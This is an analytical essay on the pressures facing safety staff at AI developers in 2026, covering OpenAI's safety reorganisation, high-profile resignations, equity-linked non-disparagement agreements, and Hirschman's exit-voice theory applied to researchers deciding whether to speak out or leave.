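In spring 2026 OpenAI put safety under Mark Chen, its chief research officer, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays reporting by The Information. In July Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, had told colleagues he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, under Glaese.

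Chen said that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He added in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Critics cited by The Next Web thought a safety team inside research would have less power to delay a product.

Within a few months, the head of safety systems had moved further from the chief executive in the formal reporting line. But rank is a poor measure of influence. Someone three levels down who sees the test results first and attends the launch meeting may have more say than someone who reports to Altman and hears about the launch on the day. Chen's plan could have increased the post's influence while lowering its rank.

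Reports also disagree about whether Heidecke left before or after the reorganisation. Zeff wrote that he left after it. The Next Web gives the same order in its article's opening sentence but the reverse in the subheading. If Heidecke had decided to leave before the reorganisation, it cannot have driven him out. Zeff quotes no explanation from him. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to launch products faster.

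### Robinson and the pace of launches

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's main releases, 12 of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he said he resigned because the company's culture was broken and its rush from launch to launch left too little room for care.

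Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson argued that these failures become larger as the systems become more capable. One of Robinson's examples was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

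Like Leike, Robinson did not say that anyone had silenced him. But he criticised OpenAI's whole method, and his criticism would still apply if his team had all the staff and information it wanted. These accounts do not show that his role lost resources before he left.

More frequent launches can make a safety post unworkable even if nobody cuts its budget. Suppose six people write the safety report for each launch, and launches go from one every twelve weeks to one every four. The time available for each report falls from 72 person-weeks to 24. Chen confirmed in his memo that OpenAI had greatly shortened its release cycles, so he and Robinson agreed about the pressure on safety staff. Chen wanted to coordinate the work better, while Robinson wanted the kind of rigour that people expect of a nuclear plant.

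### Staff who still had influence

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three of OpenAI's sharpest recent critics, describe safety jobs that worked well until the company fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" and that OpenAI encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations. Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring AI models with board members and top executives. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

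None of this sounds like a post that is impossible to stay in. The three had a reason to praise OpenAI's open culture, since they were asking the company to preserve it, but they also had reasons to criticise the company, which had just fired them. Their letter is good evidence that OpenAI had not sidelined all its safety staff by September 2026.

Leading a safety team could become unworkable while research posts remain attractive. A researcher mainly needs compute, data and colleagues, but the head of a safety team also needs other managers to accept a delay. The public record can't confirm this difference, because journalists report the departure of a head of safety but seldom notice when a junior researcher leaves.

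### Comparable cases at other developers

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI, The Information reported. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had broken up the team that reviewed its projects against its AI principles, around the time the team's leader left. Both breakups resemble the closures at OpenAI, but neither report shows that the teams had lost influence beforehand.

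*Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) describes senior researchers and safety leads who publicly resigned from Anthropic and xAI that February, as others did from OpenAI. A public resignation does not show what resources the person had. Comparing the companies would require data on the size, compute and reporting lines of each one's safety teams over several years, which the companies do not publish. OpenAI may treat its safety leads worse than its competitors do, or reporters may obtain more of its memos.

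### Four other explanations

Senior people often leave OpenAI, whatever their job. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the exits of Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics alongside those of the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. One source called the changes a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders before a stock market listing. The chief revenue officer had lasted less than a year, while Heidecke had been head of safety systems for about two years, so by length of service alone the revenue post looks harder to stay in than the safety post.

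Compute was also scarce outside safety. Dataconomy, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that the teams behind OpenAI's video and image generators had limited resources and that the company had wound down several projects unrelated to language models. A safety team's shortage of compute is therefore weaker evidence that the company was hostile to safety. Unlike the other teams, Superalignment had been publicly promised compute, but a manager short of chips may break such a promise to keep a product running.

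Better offers are a plausible reason for several of the departures. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, left to help found the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, and Leike joined Anthropic soon after resigning. But a job offer explains where people go better than why they want to leave. Someone who enjoys the work may ignore a recruiter's email, then answer a similar one a year later after losing an argument about compute.

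OpenAI may also sincerely prefer safety specialists to work within other teams. Zico Kolter, chair of the board's safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he also described separate groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy. If about 200 people do this work, closing a team of seven is a small change.

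However, OpenAI has not followed this preference consistently. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, created Mission Alignment as a separate team that September, and later dissolved that team too. On Gizmodo's generous reading, the industry is immature and OpenAI is still learning where safety checks belong. This would explain the changes without assuming ill will, but a safety lead who has to rebuild relationships with other managers after every reorganisation may still find the job impossible.

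### Budgets and meeting records

A company's own records could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful would be records of how much compute each team requested and received, when safety leads saw test results, and who was present for each launch decision.

| Explanation | Compute for safety work | Safety leads at launch decisions | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninhabitable post | Falls more than in other research teams | Attend less, or only once managers have decided | Follow these losses, and successors leave for similar reasons |
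| Scarce compute for everyone | Falls about as much as elsewhere | No change | Rise in every team that loses compute |
| Ordinary turnover | No particular pattern | No particular pattern | As common as among other senior staff |
| Better offers | No change needed | No change needed | Rise when competitors recruit |
| Preference for integration | Moves to other teams' budgets, with no fall in the total | Attend earlier and more often | Leaders of separate teams go, while specialists stay |

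The share of requested compute that a company approves could mislead an auditor. Suppose a safety team asks for 100 units in the first year and gets 80. In the second year it asks for 100 and gets 40. In the third, having learned what to expect, it asks for only 50 and gets 40. The approval rate has returned to 80%, although the team has half the compute it started with. An auditor should therefore also ask what research the team planned and then dropped. Some of Milliken's interviewees similarly kept quiet about problems because they expected that speaking up would change nothing.

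A safety lead can attend every launch meeting and still have no influence if managers have already promised customers a date. The minutes should show whether the lead received the results in time to object and whether anyone could still postpone the launch. If these conditions were met less often before a safety lead resigned, and even less often under the successor, a good job offer would not explain much of the resignation. If they were met more often after July 2026, Chen's reorganisation would have given safety staff the influence he promised, even though Heidecke left.

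## What speaking out costs a highly paid employee

A safety lead who can no longer do the job can resign and tell the public why. This can be hard even for someone with several million dollars, who doesn't need next month's salary, because staff at AI developers hold much of their wealth as shares in their employer. They have yet to earn some of those shares, and at a private company they can usually sell the rest only when the company lets them.

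### Salary, shares and vesting

Staff receive a salary, equity (shares or a right to get shares later) and often a bonus. Equity usually vests, meaning employees earn it gradually by staying. If a $4 million grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after 18 months keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. Many employers also set an initial period in which nothing vests. OpenAI told staff it had ended its six-month period, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*.

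An employee who keeps receiving new grants may never finish vesting. Suppose a researcher gets $1.5 million in shares every year, and each grant vests evenly over four years. From the fourth grant onward, the researcher always has between $2.25 million and $3.75 million in unvested shares. That amount doubles if the share price doubles.

The $1.5 million is realistic. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives it as the average stock-based pay of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Employees also received high base salaries, and CTech reports that OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses of several million dollars. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the average employee cost Anthropic $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. A few very large packages can raise such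 averages considerably, and there are no public figures for safety staff alone.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell. The company occasionally arranges a sale, called a tender offer, and can decide who takes part and how much each person sells. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic cashed out $14 billion in these sales, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

### What a stock market listing changes

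Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that people now expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the windfall at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, or nearly $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains why this average shouldn't be read as cash. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to turn their options into shares, and then pay tax. Outsiders don't know how unevenly the company has distributed the awards. About $85 billion of the total, more than a third, consists of stock units that had not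 vested when trading began, an average of $16 million per employee still to earn.

Before the listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that staff and other insiders could together sell at most 10% of their restricted holdings when trading opened. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the next release dates as 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with more after each earnings report over the following year. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November. An employee with 100,000 shares that could not yet be sold would have lost $2.3 million on paper.

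Once these restrictions end, a former employee can sell vested shares through any broker, without an invitation from the company. A listing therefore removes one means of pressure on people who have left. A current employee who leaves still gives up any unvested shares, and loses more money by doing so if the price has risen.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a class of shares for employees other than the founders. Holders can vote only on a limited set of matters and have no financial claim on the company. Such a vote could let staff object collectively without risking money, but it gives them little power against the founders' class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

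### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. They could not reveal that they had made the promise, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to another passage, which the software developer Willison quoted on his blog, leavers who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

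New OpenAI employees signed paperwork requiring them to provide a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or the company would cancel their equity. A general release usually waives legal claims against a former employer, so even a careful reader might not have been concerned. When they left, they received a much longer contract that included promises about criticism and secrecy. Even those who signed it could sell their equity only at OpenAI's tender offers, from which the company could exclude them.

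One commentator, who was not a lawyer, pointed out that the clause asked only for a general release, so a departing employee might have kept the equity by having a lawyer write a plain one. Few people would want to test that theory with most of their savings at stake and a 60-day deadline.

Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, refused to sign. His equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak in future mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

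Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the same month, also refused. According to commentary on his podcast interview, OpenAI dismissed him just before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest, and offered it to him if he signed the exit documents. Employers commonly pay for silence in this way, but Kokotajlo risked losing equity that had already vested, and that threat caused the scandal.

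Altman answered the Vox report a day later. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document, that he had not known about it, and that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai".

The following Wednesday, Vox published company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says these suggested that Altman did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Executives who sign a document have approved it, but they may not have read every clause. That explanation is less plausible for Kwon, who had signed a letter telling leavers in plain language that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units.

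OpenAI then gave way. In a memo seen by CNBC, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also promised to remove the ban from its standard departure papers and to release people from existing bans, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Some critics said that promising not to enforce a contract is weaker than cancelling it, and at first few people reported being released. Piper later said she was quite confident that OpenAI had widely withdrawn the terms.

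Even if Altman is right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity, the threat to cancel it could have worked, because a person deciding whether to sign in April 2024 could not know that OpenAI would never carry it out.

The reversal also left other restrictions in place. The "Right to Warn" letter, which Kokotajlo and others published that June, disappointed readers looking for dramatic revelations. Platformer suggested that the letter itself might explain why, since it said that broad confidentiality agreements still kept the signatories from saying more. Kokotajlo could now call OpenAI reckless in public, but he could not publish the internal evidence that might have persuaded a sceptic.

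### Non-disparagement terms at other developers

In July 2024, after questions on the internet forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote there that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, had begun removing them, and would not enforce old ones against anybody who wanted to raise a safety concern. A departing employee who refused to sign therefore lost only the severance pay. Even so, the company had advertised its openness about risk while paying some people not to criticise it, and it explained this only when outsiders asked.

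Meta has enforced such a promise. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir about the company, because of a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. The book is mainly about Meta's politics and management rather than AI. Meta's own safety researchers may have signed different terms, but they will have seen that the company is willing to go to arbitration.

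Outsiders have no complete set of the agreements that AI developers use today, but they can look at what former employees do. In October 2026 Robinson criticised OpenAI in a national magazine, and Balesni, Korbak and Wang published their letter a week after their dismissal. Whatever these four had signed did not stop them, which fits OpenAI's 2024 promise. This evidence would miss anyone who accepted money for silence.

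### A formula for the expected cost

Economists would treat the decision to speak as a gamble. The expected cost is the probability of retaliation multiplied by what the employee would lose if it happened:

**Expected cost = p × (E + W + L)**

Here *p* is the probability of retaliation, *E* is the equity lost, *W* is the income lost while out of work, and *L* is the total reduction in later earnings.

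Two hypothetical employees each think they have a 20% chance of losing their job for speaking out. An AI researcher earns $400,000 a year and has $10 million in savings and vested shares, plus another $6 million unvested. If dismissed, the researcher would be out of work for three months, then take a job that pays $200,000 a year less for three years. A bank employee earns $120,000 a year and has $300,000 in savings. If this person were dismissed, recruiters would blacklist them for three years, and their next job would pay $50,000 a year less for twelve years.

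| | AI researcher | Bank employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth, without anything unvested | $10,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Unvested shares or bonus lost (E) | $6,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Income lost while out of work (W) | $100,000 | $360,000 |
| Lower later earnings (L) | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Total loss if retaliation happens | $6,700,000 | $980,000 |
| Total loss as a share of wealth | 67% | 327% |
| Expected cost, with p = 20% | $1,340,000 | $196,000 |
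| Expected cost as a share of wealth | 13% | 65% |

The researcher stands to lose almost seven times as much money as the bank employee, but the bank employee stands to lose about five times as much as a share of wealth. The difference in what they would have left is even larger. The researcher would still have the $10 million. If the bank employee spends $80,000 a year, they would use up $240,000 in three years without work and have $60,000 left. A long lawsuit would widen the gap further, because a $400,000 legal bill like Shultz's is 4% of the researcher's wealth but more than everything the bank employee owns.

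By this measure, wealth does make people freer to speak. However, an employee may already be counting on unvested shares, having taken out a large mortgage on the strength of them or promised them to a charity. A researcher who cares little about personal comfort could still think of speaking out as giving up the vaccines or research grants that the $6 million would fund.

The researcher's loss depends heavily on the next employer. If a competitor offers $5 million in its own shares to make up for the shares left behind, the total loss falls from $6.7 million to $1.7 million, and the expected cost falls to $340,000.

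The cost also depends on when the person speaks. Someone who has resigned has already lost the unvested shares, so criticism should then cost little. OpenAI's exit terms changed this by threatening the vested equity of leavers who refused to sign. Suppose $8 million of the researcher's $10 million is vested equity, and the researcher thinks there is an even chance that the company would take it. The expected cost of refusing to sign is then $4 million, three times the cost of speaking while employed. Without the clause, it would be close to zero.

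The 20% is the least reliable of these figures, because nobody can estimate it from public records. It probably also varies with what the employee says and to whom.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only the losses from speaking out, not the benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether to speak. A researcher who expects a warning to prevent a serious accident might accept a loss of $6 million. But if they expect managers to ignore it, as some of Milliken's interviewees did, they have no reason to accept even a small social loss.

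It also leaves out attachment to the mission, to colleagues and to a professional identity, which abjection theorists consider most important. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he said he loved his team and called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because the world urgently needs to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. A committed safety researcher can reasonably fear that leaving means giving up a chance to prevent a disaster, perhaps to a less careful successor. The commitment that makes the researcher want to object is therefore also a reason to stay and be tactful.

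Employees who speak out can also lose their colleagues' trust, even if their pay is unaffected. Achiam, then at OpenAI, objected to the "Right to Warn" letter because it asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. He thought this would destroy the trust that safety staff depend on. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings," he wrote, if they know you may feel obliged to expose their launch. Achiam had a fair point about secrets, some of which could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he was also describing one way a safety job can become untenable.

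An economist could count lost standing as a cost of speaking out and ask researchers how much they would pay to avoid it. If Butler is right about recognition, this would only partly work, because someone inside the company cannot value the loss neutrally. The whistleblowers Kenny studied stayed attached to their profession's norms even when they no longer had a financial reason to.

### Money or belonging?

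Belief in the mission and financial interest are hard to separate at an AI developer, because employees who own its shares gain when the mission succeeds. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 95% of the staff signed a letter calling for the board to resign. The signatures do not show how far employees acted out of loyalty, financial interest or fear of standing out. They were waiting for a large share sale that the crisis had put in doubt, and Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, later spoke of pressure from colleagues.

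William Saunders resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024. He announced his resignation without giving a reason and answered "no comment" when asked why. In June, after OpenAI had withdrawn the threat to vested equity, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name. His financial risk had probably fallen in those four months, while his former colleagues and his profession were the same. But he was also one of thirteen signatories, and it is easier to speak out in a group.

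All four signatories of the letter who worked at OpenAI at the time stayed anonymous, although the company had just promised not to touch vested equity. They still had unvested shares and jobs to lose, so money could also explain their anonymity, as could the meetings Achiam mentioned. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name but said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer.

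Large sums do not always keep employees from leaving. Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his family's wealth, and Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta one year into a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. OpenAI gives large grants because it thinks they help keep staff, but they are meant to beat competitors' offers, which is a different problem from dissent.

Money had a stronger documented effect than the fear of disappointing friends on people who were leaving, at least while OpenAI threatened their vested equity. Nobody can say which matters more to those who stay. Any such comparison also favours money, because journalists can obtain contracts, whereas a fear of disappointing friends leaves no documents.

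Anthropic's listing offers a better test. Its staff will be able to sell more of their shares on known dates from 15 December 2026, while their colleagues and the company's mission stay much the same. If money has kept staff quiet, signed criticism from current and former employees should increase in the months after those dates, especially among people with few unvested shares left. A rise in resignations alone would be weak evidence of this, since newly rich people also leave to travel or start companies. If a sense of belonging has kept staff quiet, those who stay should be about as reluctant to criticise Anthropic publicly in late 2027 as they were before the listing.

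## What changes when staff can easily leave

Most safety researchers could soon find another good job, so they might speak up more than other employees do. But being able to leave easily also gives them less reason to stay and argue.

### Hirschman on exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this conflict in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway. The railway ran badly even though trucks competed with it, including over long distances, which should have forced it to improve. Hirschman thought competition had instead made improvement less likely, because the customers who would have complained most had switched to trucks. Losing their fares didn't worry the railway's managers much, since they could rely on public money.

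In Hirschman's theory, people in a declining organisation can leave or complain. Leaving is usually simpler, because complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing. The people who care most about quality notice the decline first, and if they have somewhere better to go, they are often the first to leave. In Hirschman's example, the most demanding parents move their children from a state school to private schools, and the state school loses the parents most likely to insist on improvements.

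Hirschman argued that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy. Managers take a complaint more seriously if they know the person could leave. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organisation, helps because it delays exit. A loyal member stays for a while and tries to change things, but can still threaten to leave.

Hirschman also considered organisations whose products affect people who have left. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic because its models seem dangerous is still exposed to any harm they cause, whereas a customer who gives up on a railway no longer suffers from its delays. Hirschman thought that someone in the researcher's position might reasonably stay for fear that the organisation would get even worse without them. If they did leave, he thought it made sense to leave in protest and fight the organisation from outside.

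### Do outside options raise or lower voice?

Later researchers tested parts of the theory, with mixed results. Caryl Rusbult and colleagues reported in 1988 that dissatisfied employees with better job alternatives were more inclined both to leave and to speak up. In a 1989 study, Michael Withey and William Cooper followed two groups of employees over time. They could predict exit fairly well but had trouble predicting voice, and the people they classified as loyal seemed trapped rather than devoted.

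Ethan Burris, James Detert and Dan Chiaburu found in *Quitting Before Leaving* (2008) that employees who intended to leave spoke up less than others. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rusbult, because having an alternative is different from having decided to take it. A job offer might make someone more willing to speak up until they accept it, after which they have little reason to argue with their boss.

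*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence about cause and effect. It uses changes in American states' unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job but have little to do with conditions at any one workplace. When benefits rose, employees made more safety complaints to the federal regulator. Unemployment benefits would matter little to a researcher with millions in shares, but the same reasoning should apply to a competitor's job offer.

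None of these studies covered AI developers. If the results apply there, safety staff should be fairly outspoken while they still hope to change something, then go quiet as they prepare to leave. Their employer could mistake this silence for satisfaction.

### How departures drain a company of critics

Departures can greatly reduce critics' share of the staff even when most critics stay each year. Suppose a company has 100 staff, 30 of whom have serious safety concerns. Each year 30% of the concerned staff leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the company hires nobody.

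| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with serious concerns | 30 | 21 | 14.7 |
| Other staff | 70 | 63 | 56.7 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 71.4 |
| Share with serious concerns | 30% | 25% | 21% |

A manager who surveys the staff after two years will find noticeably less concern than before, even though nobody has changed their mind or been silenced.

Hiring could slow or speed up the change. If the company replaces everyone who leaves at the end of each year, and 30% of the recruits are concerned, the share of concerned staff still falls from 30% to 23% after two years. If only 10% of recruits are concerned, it falls to 17%. To keep the share at 30%, the company would need 56% of its recruits to be concerned, because concerned staff make up nine of the 16 people who leave each year.

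AI developers are growing, so recruitment affects the share of concerned staff more than departures do. If this company doubled in size every year and 30% of its recruits were concerned, about 27% of its staff would be concerned after two years. If 10% of recruits were concerned, the share would be about 11%. Managers might select against concern without intending to, by favouring applicants who are excited about the product while worried applicants go elsewhere.

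OpenAI is a partial real-world example. Obsolete reported that the Safety and Security Committee set up in May 2024 initially included five senior staff besides Altman. Eleven months later, only two of the five, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the head of security, still had the same or similar jobs. John Schulman had gone to Anthropic and Weng to a startup. Aleksander Mądry was still at OpenAI, but the company had moved him from Preparedness to work on reasoning. A former senior employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all".

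These changes don't show how many critics left. Not everyone on a safety committee is a critic, and Pachocki warned publicly in September 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor them. New evidence can also create concern faster than departures remove it. According to Parekh's summary of a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. Even if the draining effect is at work at these companies, they still have worried staff.

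Where departing staff go also matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about its approach to safety. OpenAI probably lost some of its critics, but their exit brought worried people together in a company that then competed with OpenAI. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, criticised the result in an open letter to former colleagues on 1 December 2026. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), Zarkesh argued that Anthropic believed only it would take the right precautions, which gave it a reason to stay ahead and sped up the race it was founded to slow.

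### Two resignations that drew attention

Leaving can be a way to express dissent. Giving up a job over a concern shows that the person is serious about it, and journalists who would ignore a complaint may report a resignation.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, after two years of guiding safety policies and helping to shape how it built and priced its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she explained her reasons in a guest essay for the *New York Times*. She accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertising brings in money, but she worried that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*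 emphasises that she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about this.

The essay ran in a large newspaper, and technology sites reported on it. KFGO, a radio station in North Dakota, listed Hitzig's departure alongside Beiermeister's dismissal and an engineer's post about the "existential threat" of AI. Someone following the news that week could easily have remembered that OpenAI staff were worried but forgotten that one of them was worried about advertising.

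Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), published seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces them. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said that executives and senior researchers who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

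The first post had over 115 million views within a day (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). By 13 September it had 169 million, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares with about 6 million for Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. Coxon had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, so nobody could easily accuse him of trying to raise their value.

paddo, a software developer, thinks the post spread because people inside the companies confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. (KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, which carries a CNN report, gives his estimate as under 10%, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his own words.) Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic,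 wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Other events may also explain the post's reach. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had also made the danger easier to imagine. Nobody can know how far the post would have spread without Hubinger's reply, so paddo's explanation is plausible but untested.

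At least one colleague said more because Coxon had left. Joe Benton, who had quit Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he had planned to explain his decision at some point, but that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now". In Hirschman's draining effect, a critic's departure leaves fewer people speaking, but Coxon's prompted several people to speak, including two who still worked at the company.

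Critics of Coxon mostly questioned his experience. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mills, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised anyone could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows that this reply had about 20,000 views. Coxon's short stay limited what he could reveal. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to later. Coxon objected to the race itself, whereas Hitzig had objected to a particular practice that OpenAI could have changed.

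Coxon's case is also a poor example of how an organisation makes a deject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and senior colleagues defended him. A company that needed to cast out the idea that it was dangerous would be unlikely to have let its staff repeat that idea in public. Amodei did not accept the idea of a ban, though, and paddo argues that he gave up nothing by agreeing.

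### Why allies matter

An employee without such colleagues depends on outsiders, who sometimes side with the employee because the employer has been harsh. Kenny and Gaffney (2025), in *When whistleblower retaliation backfires*, call this "reprisal reversal". The employer tries to make a critic look worthless, but instead makes the critic more credible and itself less credible.

Researchers studied Chris Smalls, who supervised more than 60 people at an Amazon warehouse in New York. In March 2020, Smalls and his colleagues repeatedly reported that the company was not protecting them from Covid-19. He told journalists to expect 200 people at a walkout, knowing there would be fewer, and Amazon fired him two hours after the walkout began. The company said he had broken quarantine. Three days later, a senior lawyer's notes from an executive meeting leaked. The notes described Smalls as "not smart,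 or articulate" and included a suggestion to make him the face of the workers' movement.

Many people read the notes as racist, which gave politicians and unions who had already criticised the dismissal a new reason to be angry. Messages between personnel staff, leaked later, showed that some had expected the firing to look like retaliation. Amazon fired two office workers who had organised support for the warehouse staff, and in early May a vice-president, Tim Bray, resigned in protest and named the dismissed workers. Nine senators then asked Amazon about its policy on dismissals.

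According to the sociologist Brian Martin, whose theory Kenny and Gaffney use, a reprisal can backfire only if people see it as unjust and the news reaches an audience that cares. Allies mainly help with the audience. They can repeat the critic's account when the employer has more lawyers and press officers, and they can treat the critic as credible even if the employer calls the critic a liar. Bray could also resign from a very well-paid job and have newspapers ask him why, which the warehouse workers could not do.

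Kenny and Gaffney analysed 229 newspaper articles and broadcast transcripts, other published material, and two interviews with Smalls. They picked the case because it was exceptional, and they say smear campaigns usually work. Amazon had leaked its own insult when much of the public was at home, frightened and online, shortly before the Black Lives Matter protests. The support did not get Smalls his job back, though he later led a successful union campaign.

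Balesni, Korbak and Wang had allies too, including some in Congress. But no insulting memo about them has leaked, and OpenAI agreed with their recommendations in the memo it released, so the public had much less to be outraged about. A careful employer can therefore avoid most of the backlash, whether or not its reasons are good.

### Bengio's call and the case for staying

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had trained on his work. He urged those who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies, arguing that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship (Bengio, 2026).

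Bengio wrote that he had once ignored warnings about his research because he wanted to continue it, and he suspects that others are doing the same. He quoted Coxon's description of an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part as safe as possible. Unlike the employees Morrison and Milliken described, these employees can easily name the danger in front of one another, but they have a similar sense of futility because they doubt that anyone could stop the race.

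Bengio also has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and told readers that it needed "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and his appeal suggests what people could do after they resign.

He conceded one good reason to stay: employees have far more information and resources than the public. For example, the employees in the Axios report were arguing about models that outsiders could not examine. An employee who leaves can no longer join the argument or test the next model. The other main reason came from Benton, who said many safety researchers he knew felt that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. They also felt that by continuing they might take part in enormous harm.

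Hirschman had seen officials reason this way during the Vietnam War. He drew on James Thomson, who had left the White House staff and described an "effectiveness trap" in which officials kept quiet about a policy to preserve their influence for a more important occasion later. Those who did object could become so familiar that their objections had no effect. President Johnson greeted one such aide with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A safety researcher can avoid the trap by deciding in advance what would make them resign, such as the release of a model after a failed test, and telling a colleague.

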